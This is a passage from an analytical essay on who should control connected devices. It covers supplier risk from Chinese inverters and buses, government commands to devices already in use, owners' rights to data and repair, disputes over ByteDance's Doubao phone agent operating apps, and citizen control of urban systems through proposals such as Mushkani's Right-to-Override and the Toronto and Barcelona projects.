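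The argument for excluding suppliers requires evidence about what a foreign government might do, as well as about the device. It is fairly easy to show that a manufacturer could interfere, because remote updates are so common, and most of the public debate concerns this possibility. Evidence that anyone has interfered is much rarer.

Solar inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses, and many connect to the internet. In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who took apart Chinese inverters had found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. These devices could have let someone bypass the security software that electricity companies use to block outside access. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined. Its sources did not identify the manufacturers,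 so no manufacturer could answer a specific accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it saw as an inflated idea of national security. The devices might be deliberate back doors or standard parts that nobody listed.

The same report contained stronger evidence on a separate question, whether electrical equipment can be disabled from abroad. According to people familiar with the matter, someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The motive seems to have been commercial, so the incident is closer to the bricking that Tusikov describes than to an act of war. If the account is right, it is good evidence that this ability exists, but weak evidence about what the Chinese government would do with it.

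Finance.ua's *The EU bans Chinese solar inverters over cyber threats* quotes an unnamed EU official who described "serious" economic and cybersecurity risks, based on secret and public information from several member states. The official said that in the worst case some countries could cause blackouts, referring to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Outsiders can't assess the secret part of the evidence.

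The EU's main action so far has been to restrict its own funding. pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026) reports that the European Commission has issued guidance to keep EU funds away from projects that use these inverters. Projects already in preparation and connected to the EU grid could qualify for a transitional period if the Commission received notice of them by 1 May 2026 and a submission for decision before 1 November. Projects with no link to the EU grid have until 15 April 2027 to phase the inverters out. There are exceptions, such as when changing supplier would delay a project by more than a year. The guidance does not stop households from buying Chinese inverters with their own money or require the removal of those already on roofs.

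European manufacturers stand to gain from the funding ban. Their trade association, the European Solar Manufacturing Council, called it "a truly bold decision" that could help revive manufacturing, according to PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026). The unnamed official insisted that the ban was a security measure, not industrial policy, noting that Japanese and South Korean companies remain eligible. Erika Langerova, an energy researcher in Prague, told PV Tech that it was "basic risk management, not protectionism". A measure can serve both purposes, so the industry's enthusiasm does not refute the security case, but it is a reason to make the evidence for that case public.

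The policy is still changing. *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026), published in September, describes a draft that would target particular companies instead of countries of origin. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that in October a group advising the Commission recommended wider restrictions, covering components and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including plug-in systems. A ban covering China and other countries considered high-risk could affect around 14% of forecast European solar demand to 2030, according to *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026).

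According to pv magazine, Lithuania took the narrower step of banning remote Chinese access to the systems that manage solar, wind and storage facilities, without excluding the equipment itself. If the danger is remote access, this ban addresses it more directly than a rule about where EU money goes. But the ban may be harder to enforce if the equipment contains undocumented radios.

The tests of Chinese buses in Norway produced clearer technical evidence. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, examined a new bus made by the Chinese company Yutong and an older one made by the Dutch company VDL in isolation at a facility inside a mountain. Ruter found that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network for software updates and diagnostics, which gave the company access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer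 could, in theory, stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, and it found that the cameras had no internet connection. Yutong replied that it obeys the laws of the places where its vehicles operate, stores the data encrypted in Frankfurt, and uses it only for maintenance and improvement. These assurances are about data and do not remove Yutong's ability to disable a bus, which any manufacturer with the same update system would have. Ruter sensibly planned stricter security requirements for future purchases and said it could disconnect the buses by removing their SIM cards.

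The United States has gone furthest with cars. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of passenger vehicles if their software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks has a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban applies from model year 2027, and it has begun to affect cars sold in 2026 because carmakers usually start selling a model year's cars in the previous calendar year. A similar ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. The department argued that a foreign adversary could collect sensitive data or manipulate cars remotely. It did not base the rule on a case of China or Russia doing so to American drivers, and the Chinese government accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security.

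A government doesn't have to wait for an attack before acting. A foreign state that planned to shut down a power grid would have good reason to keep the plan secret, so the absence of past interference is only mildly reassuring. But the same reasoning could justify excluding almost any foreign product with a network connection, so officials should have to show that a particular supplier could do serious harm and that a less drastic remedy, such as cutting off the supplier's remote access, would not be enough. On the public evidence, this is easier to show for equipment that could destabilise a grid than for a bus whose operator can remove the SIM card.

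### Commands to devices already in use

The external-cost argument can sometimes justify a government sending commands directly to people's devices. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted malware from hundreds of home and office routers in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese state had hijacked the routers to hide attacks on American infrastructure. Most were old models that no longer received updates, so neither the manufacturers nor the owners were likely to act. The US Justice Department said the FBI had tested the commands beforehand and collected no content from the routers. It also said owners could reverse the FBI's protective changes by restarting their routers.

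That operation had one purpose, a court's approval and temporary effects. It also did not depend on permanent police access to every router, which many proposals for state control would need. Schneier can imagine wanting the police to be able to disable a moving car remotely and safely, which would end high-speed chases, but he "definitely" does not want hackers to be able to do the same. Yeleuov would never allow a command to stop a moving car.

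A device that accepts official commands can often report back too, so surveillance is a worry. The FBI once obtained court orders requiring a company that ran an in-car emergency service to listen to conversations through a car's microphone. In 2003, a US federal appeals court ruled against the FBI because the listening had stopped the emergency service from working properly. This is some evidence that courts can restrain the police. But the ruling depended on the disruption to the service, so a system that let the car call for help while the FBI listened might have been allowed.

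Requiring a warrant would reduce casual surveillance, provided that judges are independent and examine each request. It offers much less protection where the government itself is the problem. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes on people's phones red to stop them from protesting about bank deposits they could not withdraw. A red code barred its holder from public transport. The system was officially only for public health, but the officials ignored that limit. The authorities later punished several of them, but the protesters had already lost their chance to demonstrate. A car that the state can immobilise would be an even more effective way to keep someone away from a demonstration. Schneier wants technology that denies "evil governments" the tools of repression, because he does not think good laws should be the only defence.

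Officials also make mistakes. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state and took 38 minutes to send a correction. People who got the alert could still decide what to do, but a mistaken command to thousands of cars would take that choice away. A log of who sent the command would help only with the later investigation. It is better to require a second official to approve each command, limit how many devices it can reach, and make it expire automatically, because these safeguards can prevent a mistake or limit its effects.

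Intruders are the hardest problem because warrant requirements don't stop them. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people listened to the mobile phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. They took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's network equipment for lawful police use, and altered the software to hide their activity from the logs. Logging is a standard answer to fears about official access, but here it failed along with the system it was supposed to monitor. A log is more useful if it is kept on a separate system that the people sending commands cannot change, though that would not have kept the intruders out.

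These cases are strong evidence against building a dedicated government access route into every car or lock. Schneier similarly argues, about the FBI's demands for access to computers, that the security of the systems should come before the convenience of the police. A public authority could instead order the manufacturer to act through its existing update system. Samsung's update to the remaining Galaxy Note 7 phones came close to this, since it followed a formal recall and a public explanation of the danger, and it gave intruders no additional way in.

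Using the manufacturer as an intermediary also creates a risk. A government with power over the company could give it a secret order, and the owner might see only that the device had stopped working. European officials fear this from China. Police orders to robotaxis and grid operators' commands to home equipment already need rules about who may give them and when. For any other device, a government should by default need a public legal power and, except in an emergency, a court order for each use. It should also have to notify the owner promptly unless a judge allows a delay.

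## The case for control by owners and users

A duty to notify owners makes sense only if they have some claim on the device. People defend that claim with arguments from property, autonomy and security. These arguments rest on different premises, which is easy to miss when all three favour the same person, as they do for a thermostat in the home of the person who bought it.

The property argument is that buying a device should give the owner control over its software. Someone who buys a hammer may lend it, alter it or destroy it, as long as nobody else gets hurt. A thermostat's software determines what it does, so a buyer with no say over the software has bought much less than it seemed. Manufacturers reply that the customer owns the object but only has a licence to use the software. Most contracts do say this, but the property argument is an objection to that arrangement. The manufacturers'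 reply is stronger if the seller said clearly before the sale that the price covered a few years of service. The FTC's survey suggests that sellers rarely do so.

People should be able to direct what happens in their own homes and what software does in their name. A connected device acts in someone's home, often on a guess about what that person wants, so that person should be able to set its goals and reject its guesses. This argument from autonomy supports control by whoever lives with the device, including a tenant or a teenager, even if someone else paid for it.

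A device that obeys someone other than the person who relies on it is a security risk, because that other party can use it against them, and so can anyone who steals the other party's password. A manufacturer's good intentions only partly reduce this risk, since another company can buy the manufacturer and a government can give it orders. This argument supports giving owners the final say over a device without making them do all the maintenance, because owners are often careless about security themselves.

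### Doctorow's owners and users

The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow combined these concerns in a talk, *The Coming Civil War Over General Purpose Computers* (2012). A general-purpose computer can run any program that someone writes for it. *Cory Doctorow at 28c3* (Williamson, 2012) summarises an earlier talk in which he warned that attempts by industry and government to control computing would endanger personal liberty. He reasoned that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody objects to. Companies that want such a computer have to add software that watches and overrules the owner.

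By 2012 Doctorow was talking about computers that people put their bodies into, such as cars and aeroplanes, and computers they put into their bodies, such as pacemakers. He contrasted "lockdown", in which a computer runs only what its manufacturer trusts, with "certainty", in which its owner can know exactly what it is running. He preferred certainty but accepted a credible case for letting authorities overrule the owners of aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, and probably of self-driving cars.

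Even if owners won that fight, Doctorow's question would remain: "what rights do owners owe users?" An employer owns the laptop an employee types on, and a school owns the one a pupil takes home. Giving owners complete control over their computers therefore includes control over computers that other people depend on. The property argument can't resolve this problem, because by definition it favors the owner.

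### When owners harm other people

Suppose a man pays a garage to rewrite the engine software in his diesel pickup so that the emission controls stop working. He gets more power, and people who live along his route breathe dirtier air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 2020 that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade. It compared the extra nitrogen oxides to the effect of adding more than 9 million unaltered trucks to the road.

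The property argument doesn't protect an owner who alters his car's software to disable its emission controls, because it covers only what owners can do without hurting others. The US Clean Air Act forbids the alteration. It is harder to say whether he should be able to inspect the software. In July 2015 the EPA opposed letting owners bypass the digital locks on car software, partly because they might disable emission controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of writing software that detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. Researchers had uncovered the problem by driving cars with measuring equipment on board, since the locks that kept owners from tampering with the software also hid the manufacturer's cheating. Inspecting software doesn't harm other people, so the case for a right to inspect it is much stronger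 than the case for a right to alter the software that controls the exhaust or the brakes.

In a shared home, the owner of connected devices may use them to abuse the people who live there. Nellie Bowles of the New York Times interviewed more than 30 people in 2018, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers. They described air conditioners that switched off without anyone touching them, front-door codes that changed every day and doorbells that rang when nobody was there. Usually one partner had installed the devices and knew the passwords. In the same year, an English court jailed a man for 11 months after he listened to his estranged wife through the wall-mounted tablet that controlled the lights and heating.

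An abuser may have paid for every device and hold the only account, so a rule based only on ownership would give him control. The autonomy and security arguments support giving control to his partner, who lives with a lock that someone else controls. California took a similar position on cars in 2024, when it passed a law requiring manufacturers to cut off an abuser's remote access within two business days of a valid request from a survivor.

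Locks and thermostats could show, on the device itself, everyone who can operate them remotely, and have a button that cuts off all remote access. That would help, but an abuser could press the button too, and a sudden disconnection might tell him that his partner is preparing to leave. A physical key and a dial are simpler and more dependable, as long as they work whatever the account holder does.

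A landlord has a legitimate interest in how a rented flat is heated, as well as legal title. Frozen pipes can ruin the building, and some landlords pay for the heating. These concerns justify a minimum temperature in winter, and perhaps an upper limit if the landlord pays, but the tenant should choose the temperature between them. They give the landlord no reason to see when the tenant is at home, which many thermostats can detect. Tenants have had some success in disputes over locks. In 2019 a group in New York reached a settlement in which their landlord agreed to provide physical keys as well as an app-operated lock.

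A visitor recorded by a doorbell didn't buy it and doesn't live there, so the property argument and most of the autonomy argument don't help them, but data protection law does. In 2021 an English county court ruled in favour of Mary Fairhurst, whose neighbour had installed several cameras and a Ring doorbell. The judge accepted that a doorbell might incidentally record video of passers-by, but objected to the microphones because they picked up conversations much further away than was reasonable for preventing crime. The ruling limits what a householder may record but gives visitors no power to operate the doorbell, which seems about right.

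### What the law lets users read

The EU's Data Act is the broadest attempt so far to give users rights over connected devices. Heuking's *DATA ACT* (2026), a German law firm's guide for companies, explains that since 12 September 2025 users have been able to obtain data that their devices generate and that is readily available to the company. They can also have the company send the data to someone else, such as an independent repairer. These rights extend to devices already on the market.

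Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can get the data easily, securely and free of charge, in a format that other software can read, and directly from the device where this is relevant and technically feasible. Manufacturers don't have to retrofit older products. In Heuking's example, a company that brings out a series of machines in August 2026 can still supply that series without direct access, but a successor series brought out in October must comply.

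The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product or has a contractual right to use it temporarily, so it should cover many tenants as well as owners. Heuking warns that companies leasing out machines can no longer reserve the data for themselves. A partner named in neither the purchase contract nor the lease has a much weaker position.

The definition of a connected product also has a gap. In Heuking's view, these duties do not apply to a household appliance that processes its operating data entirely on the device and has no external interface. The firm advises manufacturers to "make deliberate use" of this freedom, although it admits that the law is unclear in borderline cases. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the duties by building a device that sends data to nobody, which would be good for privacy but would also prevent the owner from seeing the data.

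Even full access to data gives users only limited power. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating down at eleven because its software has inferred that everyone is asleep. The Data Act lets the user obtain the temperature readings and pass them to an energy adviser, but not delete the inference, refuse the next update or send the thermostat a command. The engineer who said that iLife had disabled his robot vacuum might have used such a right to find out what happened, but not to make the vacuum start. Data can still help indirectly, as evidence in a complaint or by making it easier to switch to a competitor.

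In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a company could refuse to disclose trade secrets if it showed a high risk that they would leak to countries with weaker protection. Public authorities could demand companies' data only in public emergencies. The amendments, which need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states, would not give users any power to direct a device.

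### What the law lets owners repair

Right-to-repair law comes closer to giving owners control over the device itself. Under an EU directive that member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, manufacturers must repair certain products at a reasonable price even after the guarantee has expired. These include washing machines, fridges and phones, but not thermostats, door locks or cars. Manufacturers of the listed products also may not use contract terms or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason.

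Repair laws in the United States vary by state. Oregon's, passed in 2024, bans many uses of "parts pairing", in which software rejects a working spare part because the manufacturer has not approved it. Federal copyright law lets owners bypass digital locks to repair many kinds of device, under exemptions that come up for renewal every three years. But the exemptions don't allow anyone to sell owners the tools to do this, so in practice they mostly help people with technical skills.

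These laws mainly help owners restore a device to the way its manufacturer designed it. Massachusetts went further in 2020, when about three-quarters of voters approved a law giving car owners and independent garages wireless access to a car's mechanical data. The law also lets them send commands to the car's components when a repair requires it. In 2023 the federal road safety agency warned that hackers could use such remote access to operate the steering or brakes of many cars at once. Two months later it suggested a compromise in which garages could connect wirelessly from close to the car, using a connection that someone in another country could not reach.

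### Commands that stay in the house

Local control applies the same idea to the home by keeping commands on the household's own network. The Wemo products that kept working through HomeKit were controlled this way.

The Matter standard, first released in 2022, sets out how a device checks who may send it such commands. During set-up, the owner usually scans a code, and a controller, such as a smart speaker or a hub, gives the device a digital certificate. The device then accepts encrypted commands only from controllers with matching credentials and the right permissions. A device can belong to several companies' systems at once, so a household can operate the same lock through both an Apple hub and a Google one. The standard has separate permissions for viewing, operating and administering a device, although home apps don't always show owners these choices.

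Home Assistant, a free open-source program, lets people run the hub themselves on a small computer at home. It works with Matter and with thousands of other products, and its documentation labels each connection as local or dependent on a cloud. The label matters because a manufacturer can cut off a connection that depends on its cloud. In 2023 Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, blocked unofficial software from its servers, and Home Assistant had to remove the connection. Chamberlain said that fewer than 0.2% of its users had been generating more than half of the traffic. Some owners then wired a small circuit board to the opener so they could operate the door from their own network.

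With local control, a device can keep its basic functions after the manufacturer disappears, and the hub can still run schedules that involve several devices. Security fixes stop, though, because most devices accept only software signed by the manufacturer. Owners can reduce the risk by blocking the device from the internet. Features outside the common standard may exist only in the manufacturer's app and be lost when the app stops working. A voice assistant that relies on a language model on a remote server stops working when the connection fails. Anyone who wants to unlock the door from another city has to set up a secure connection or pay a company to provide one.

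Local control is therefore a good answer to withdrawn services and to most of the security argument. It doesn't protect an abused partner, because whoever administers the hub can lock everyone else out without any company noticing. It suits people who enjoy maintaining a small computer, who are probably a minority.

### Whether apps must also consent to an owner's AI agent

A device that obeys its owner can still be of little use if other companies refuse to deal with it. On 1 December 2025 the Chinese manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with a built-in AI agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The agent, called Doubao, reads the screen and simulates taps, so it can operate an app without an agreement with the app's developer. *Why ByteDance's AI phone is getting blocked by China's biggest apps* (Singh, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Doubao compared prices across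 several shops and placed an order with the cheapest, though the user still had to complete the payment.

Within days, users were logged out of the messaging app WeChat when Doubao tried to operate it, and two banks' apps told users to disable the agent, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. WeChat denied taking any specific action against Doubao and suggested that its routine risk controls had responded automatically. ByteDance suspended the agent's gaming, banking and payment functions.

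The case for user control is that the phone belongs to the user, the agent acts on the user's instructions, and the user could make each of the agent's taps by hand. Lü (2026) points out in *151 apps refuse to connect to the Doubao phone assistant* that people can still open the apps that have refused Doubao and operate them manually.

The companies behind the apps have some good replies. A WeChat conversation includes messages from people who never agreed to let ByteDance's software read them. Game companies have to stop players from automating their moves. In an interview that Singh cites, a security executive asked who is responsible if an agent sends money to the wrong person: "the user, Doubao, or us?" The user's consent doesn't settle these problems, because others bear some of the risk.

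Apps also have commercial reasons to refuse Doubao. Wan (2026), in *ByteDance's Doubao phone promotes AI operation of apps*, notes that online shops earn money by steering customers through search results and advertisements, which an agent could bypass. ByteDance also sells advertising and runs its own shopping business, so its rivals would be giving a competitor access to their apps. According to UDN's *Doubao phone meets refusal from over a hundred apps*, Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the shopping company Alibaba are both promoting their own agents. The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi have also refused Doubao, and protecting bank transfers is very unlikely to be their reason.

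ByteDance tried to settle the matter with a protocol in September 2026, when it released a consumer version of the agent. For 30 days, Doubao would in principle operate only apps whose developers had explicitly agreed. After that, Wan explains, it would gradually begin to operate apps whose developers had not refused, depending on the risk. Developers could also forbid particular actions, such as reading a sensitive page or deleting something. By 14 October, developers of at least 151 apps had refused, and some outlets counted 155. Lianhe Zaobao's *Doubao phone assistant limits AI operation of financial apps* reports that a week later the list had grown to 166 and ByteDance had itself restricted the agent's use of banking, payment and credit apps.

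ByteDance's protocol would eventually have treated a developer's silence as permission, but a notice from the Chinese industry ministry on 6 November treats it as refusal. According to ITHome's (2026) summary, app stores must get developers to declare by electronic signature whether they accept agents, and an agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not agreed. According to a Korean commentary in OhmyNews (2026), the notice and industry guidelines from September together require the consent of both the user and the app.

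An American court came closer to siding with the user, but on a narrower question. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose web browser contains an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order that had barred the agent from Amazon's site. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court found on the evidence so far that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help, because the user's own browser communicated with them. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim under an anti-hacking law. The court said it was not giving AI agents broad immunity, and the case continues. The ruling also leaves largely open whether an app may use technical means to block an agent, as happened to Doubao.

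Apps can also offer AI agents an official connection. World Journal's *China's AI agent craze sets off a platform war* describes Alibaba's assistant, which uses authorised connections to Alibaba's own services and logs everything it does. This is safer than simulated tapping and makes mistakes easier to trace, but the app's owner decides which functions the agent can use.

The Chinese rule gives every developer a veto, but the good arguments for requiring consent don't justify one that broad. A bank or a messaging service should be able to refuse an agent that could lose a customer's money or read other people's messages. A shop that objects only because an agent ignores its advertisements has a much weaker claim to overrule the phone's owner. OhmyNews proposes that South Korea adopt criteria to separate legitimate refusals from unfair blocking, which would be better than accepting every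 refusal or none. With many household devices, the owner can avoid the problem when choosing what to buy. A lock that supports Matter, for example, accepts commands from any compatible controller the owner has paired with it, even if the lock's manufacturer dislikes the controller's software.

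## The case for collective control by citizens

People can replace a lock they dislike, but not a traffic signal, a street sensor or the software that decides which neighbourhoods lose power when electricity runs short. Botero Arcila (2025) points out in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* that people have little or no choice about their exposure to such systems, because public agencies use them in public places.

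In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford sorts connected systems by two questions economists ask about any good: how easily someone can keep others from using it, and whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A smart speaker is a private good, which a market can handle, and national defence is a public good, which suits governments. Many things fall in between, and green-light time at a crossing seems to be one of them. A city can't reserve it for paying customers, but every second the software gives to cars makes people on foot wait longer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom called such things common-pool resources and found that the people who share one can often govern it themselves.

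The argument for giving citizens collective control of these systems has five premises:

1. Some connected systems affect everyone in a place, and the people there cannot opt out.
2. Such a system follows one set of rules at a time, so separate individual choices cannot settle what it does.
3. The rules determine who waits, who sits in the cold and whose movements the sensors record, which is partly a question of values.
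4. People who bear the consequences of a decision like this should have a say in it.
5. Elected governments do not give them enough of a say.

The first three are hard to dispute, and the fourth is an ordinary democratic principle. The fifth needs the most defence, because an elected city council is already a form of collective control by citizens.

There are some good reasons to think that electing a council doesn't give citizens enough control. A voter chooses between whole political programmes every few years, and the signal timing outside a care home is unlikely to decide an election. Wheelchair users are a minority everywhere, and children and many foreign residents cannot vote at all. The council may also have little power over the system, either because a separate public corporation runs it or because a higher level of government has authority over it, as San Francisco found with Waymo's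 robotaxis.

But these reasons don't justify giving an unelected group the final word. Voters can remove councillors, but people who merely claim to speak for the community may not be accountable to anyone. It is easier to defend letting such a group suspend a system temporarily and make the responsible officials reconsider.

### The Right-to-Override

Rashid Mushkani, a researcher in Montreal, has worked out a detailed version of such a power. Existing rules such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. However, Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, argues that they leave open who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system, and on what evidence. He proposes three levels of override:

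| Override | Who orders it | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | The engineer on duty | Immediate danger to people or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | An official the city designates | Fairness, accessibility or service quality has passed an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board with community representatives | Harm that is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

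Any resident may ask for an override, but only the official or the board can grant the two longer ones. They must cite a measurement that has passed its limit, whereas the engineer can act on a plausible danger before the evidence is complete. A board hold also requires public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

Mushkani suggests default limits that each city would adjust through public deliberation. One is a predicted rate of one hazardous event per 10,000 hours. Another is 30 minutes of lost access in a day for a designated group, which might be wheelchair users who depend on a lift. The limit for service quality varies by service.

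The remaining limit concerns fairness between groups, which he measures with a disparity ratio:

**disparity ratio = (harm to the group ÷ the group's baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ everyone else's baseline)**

In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity people wanted but didn't get, and the baseline is all the electricity they wanted. If a protected group loses 12% of its demand and everyone else loses 10%, the ratio is 1.2, which is his default limit.

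An override switches the system to a fallback, a simpler way of running that engineers have tested in advance. For electricity, power cuts rotate between areas and skip clinics and lifts. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24 degrees. Traffic signals follow a fixed timetable with a walk phase in every cycle, and the red light for pedestrians lasts no more than 60 seconds.

### What the simulations found

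Mushkani consulted city staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants about which harms to measure and which services to protect. He then tested the overrides on three simulated systems, using only synthetic data.

The power simulation covered one day of shortage and divided customers into a protected group, with medical or accessibility needs, and everyone else. Under the ordinary controller, the protected group went without 49.72 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the others without 26.78. The others used about three times as much electricity in total, so the protected group's cut was 5.61 times as large relative to its use. The override lowered this disparity ratio to 0.69. Mushkani held the total cut at 76.51 MWh in both runs to isolate how it was distributed.

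Other customers therefore had to lose the supply that the protected group gained. Their losses rose from 26.78 to 62.29 MWh, and a ratio below 1 means they now lost a larger share of their demand than the protected group did. Favouring the protected group may well be right if a power cut would stop somebody's breathing equipment, but it is a choice about whose needs come first.

At the simulated traffic signals, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the mean delay for vehicles rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds. Buses also ran more regularly. In the third simulation, older people used a community centre until ten in the evening, but the heating software lowered the temperature at eight. Staff overrode the software, which spared the visitors two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1% of the building's consumption.

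The size of these apparently modest costs depends on the systems Mushkani built for comparison. He gave the ordinary power controller cost weights that put the protected group at a disadvantage, so 5.61 does not estimate how unfair real grids are. His algorithm also applies a fallback as soon as a measurement passes its limit, although his written policy requires the official or the board to decide on the longer overrides. The results are therefore evidence about the fallbacks, but only a trial with real people could show whether a board of residents would order them at the right times.

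### A guarantee that fails

Mushkani also offers a mathematical guarantee, Lemma 1, that would be useful to the protected group, but it is false. According to the lemma, if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below some cap at every step, such as every hour, the ratio for the whole period will also stay at or below the cap. The proof treats the sum of the hourly percentages as the percentage lost over the whole period, which doesn't follow when demand changes from hour to hour.

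Two hours are enough to show the problem:

| | Protected group's demand | Protected group's loss | Others' demand | Others' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour one | 90 MWh | 45 MWh | 10 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Hour two | 10 MWh | 0 | 90 MWh | 0 |
| Both hours | 100 MWh | 45 MWh | 100 MWh | 5 MWh |

In hour one, both groups lose half their supply, so the ratio is 1. In hour two, nobody loses anything, so the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the lemma's condition still holds because the protected group's loss is within the cap. Over both hours, the protected group loses 45% of its demand and the others lose 5%, so the ratio is 9.

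The lemma does hold if the two groups' demand rises and falls in proportion. If the protected group always wants *c* times as much electricity as the others, the hourly rule limits its loss in each hour to the cap times *c* times the others' loss. Adding up the hours and dividing by each group's total demand gives the same cap for the whole period. Real groups' demand may not stay in proportion, because people who use medical equipment at home need power all day, while many of their neighbours are out at work. A midday shortage could therefore be similar to hour one.

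A better controller could not fully solve the problem either. In the example, it must cut 50 MWh in hour one, even with a forecast of the shortage. Cutting off the other customers completely saves only 10 MWh, so the protected group still loses 40, and the ratio is 4. A city would therefore have to decide whether to limit unfairness in each hour or over the whole shortage, and accept that the second limit may sometimes be impossible to meet. The error does not affect the simulated fall to 0.69, which compares losses over the full day.

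### Toronto's data trust

Attempts at collective control have mostly concerned data. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a competition to plan Quayside, a district on Toronto's waterfront. According to CBA National's *Designing data trusts*, the district's cameras and sensors would have recorded everything from traffic and cycling to energy use in private homes.

A company can't ask every passer-by for consent, so Sidewalk Labs proposed an Urban Data Trust. A data trust is an independent body that decides who may collect and use certain data, on behalf of the people with an interest in that data. Anyone who wanted to put a sensor in the district's public spaces, including Sidewalk Labs, would have had to apply to the trust and explain the benefit. The trust could have set conditions, audited applicants and removed the sensors of anyone who broke the rules. Of the five powers,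 it would have had a lot of control over reading data and some over stopping devices, but none over the goals of the district's systems.

In *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, Scassa (2020) explains why the plan failed. She is a law professor who sat on an advisory panel to Waterfront Toronto, the public corporation in charge of the site. The community would have had only one of the trust's five seats, with the others going to a data-governance expert and representatives of universities, business and the public sector. If the elected city council had decided to put sensors on streetlights across Toronto, it would have needed the trust's permission in this district, and the trust could have refused. A civic group counting park visitors with an app or an environmentalist measuring air quality would also have needed permission.

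Sidewalk Labs also designed the trust without giving the people affected a way to work out what they wanted from it. Scassa thinks this undermined the trust's legitimacy. That seems right, because a company that writes the rules for the body supervising it keeps a good deal of control, even if it later has to ask that body for permission.

Waterfront Toronto was a weak check on the company. Three governments owned it, but it had its own board and was not subject to freedom of information law. Botero Arcila adds that it had little digital expertise and that its role seems to have let city officials avoid full political responsibility. In February 2019, residents launched the #BlockSidewalk campaign. Two months later, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three governments, arguing that only elected legislators could make such privacy rules.

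The campaigners got some of what they wanted. In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and leave all digital governance to the public corporation. According to Waterfront Toronto's *Overview of Realignment of MIDP Threshold Issue Resolution*, the project also shrank from 190 acres to 12. Waterfront Toronto mentioned privacy concerns from the public and Ontario's privacy commissioner. In The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*, Joe Cressy, a city councillor on the corporation's board, welcomed the end of the trust because it made government responsible, as he thought it should be.

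Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020. It blamed the economic effects of the pandemic, though many people suspected that local opposition was the real reason. The trust never supervised any sensors, so Toronto is evidence of how not to set one up, but not of how a well-designed one would perform. Botero Arcila knew of no such intermediary that had succeeded across a city, although some have worked in medicine and science. Citizens influenced the project through protest and a lawsuit, and the new terms left them with no formal power over what remained of it.

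### Barcelona's sensors

Barcelona tried to give citizens control over data they had collected themselves. DECODE, an EU-funded project, ran two pilots there and two in Amsterdam. The project had 14 European partners and lasted three years (Carey, 2020, *Amsterdam and Barcelona breaking new ground on data*).

In one Barcelona pilot, residents received kits for measuring noise and air pollution. The software encrypted the readings, and each participant decided whether to share them with neighbours, the city or the public. DECODE (2019) reported that people were more comfortable sharing data from a sensor outside the house than from one inside, and that many wanted to use the results for collective action on the environment. Participants also noticed problems that individual consent can't solve. The readings might reveal that nobody was at home, and a noise sensor also picks up the neighbours,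 so some people wondered whether the neighbours should have to agree.

The other pilot let users of Decidim, the city's online platform for public participation, sign petitions without revealing their identity to the platform. It ran for six months and included debates about how the city should govern data (Calleja López, 2019, *Building alternatives*). It reached just over 200 people in a city of about 1.6 million. DECODE claimed that a manifesto from these debates contributed to the city's new policy on ethical data management, but this was the project's assessment of its own work.

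The technology worked, and other developers had begun testing part of it by the time the project ended, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. This was a better result than Toronto's. Participants controlled only their own readings, though. They could show the council that a street was too noisy, but the council still decided what to do about the traffic.

### When citizens can only advise

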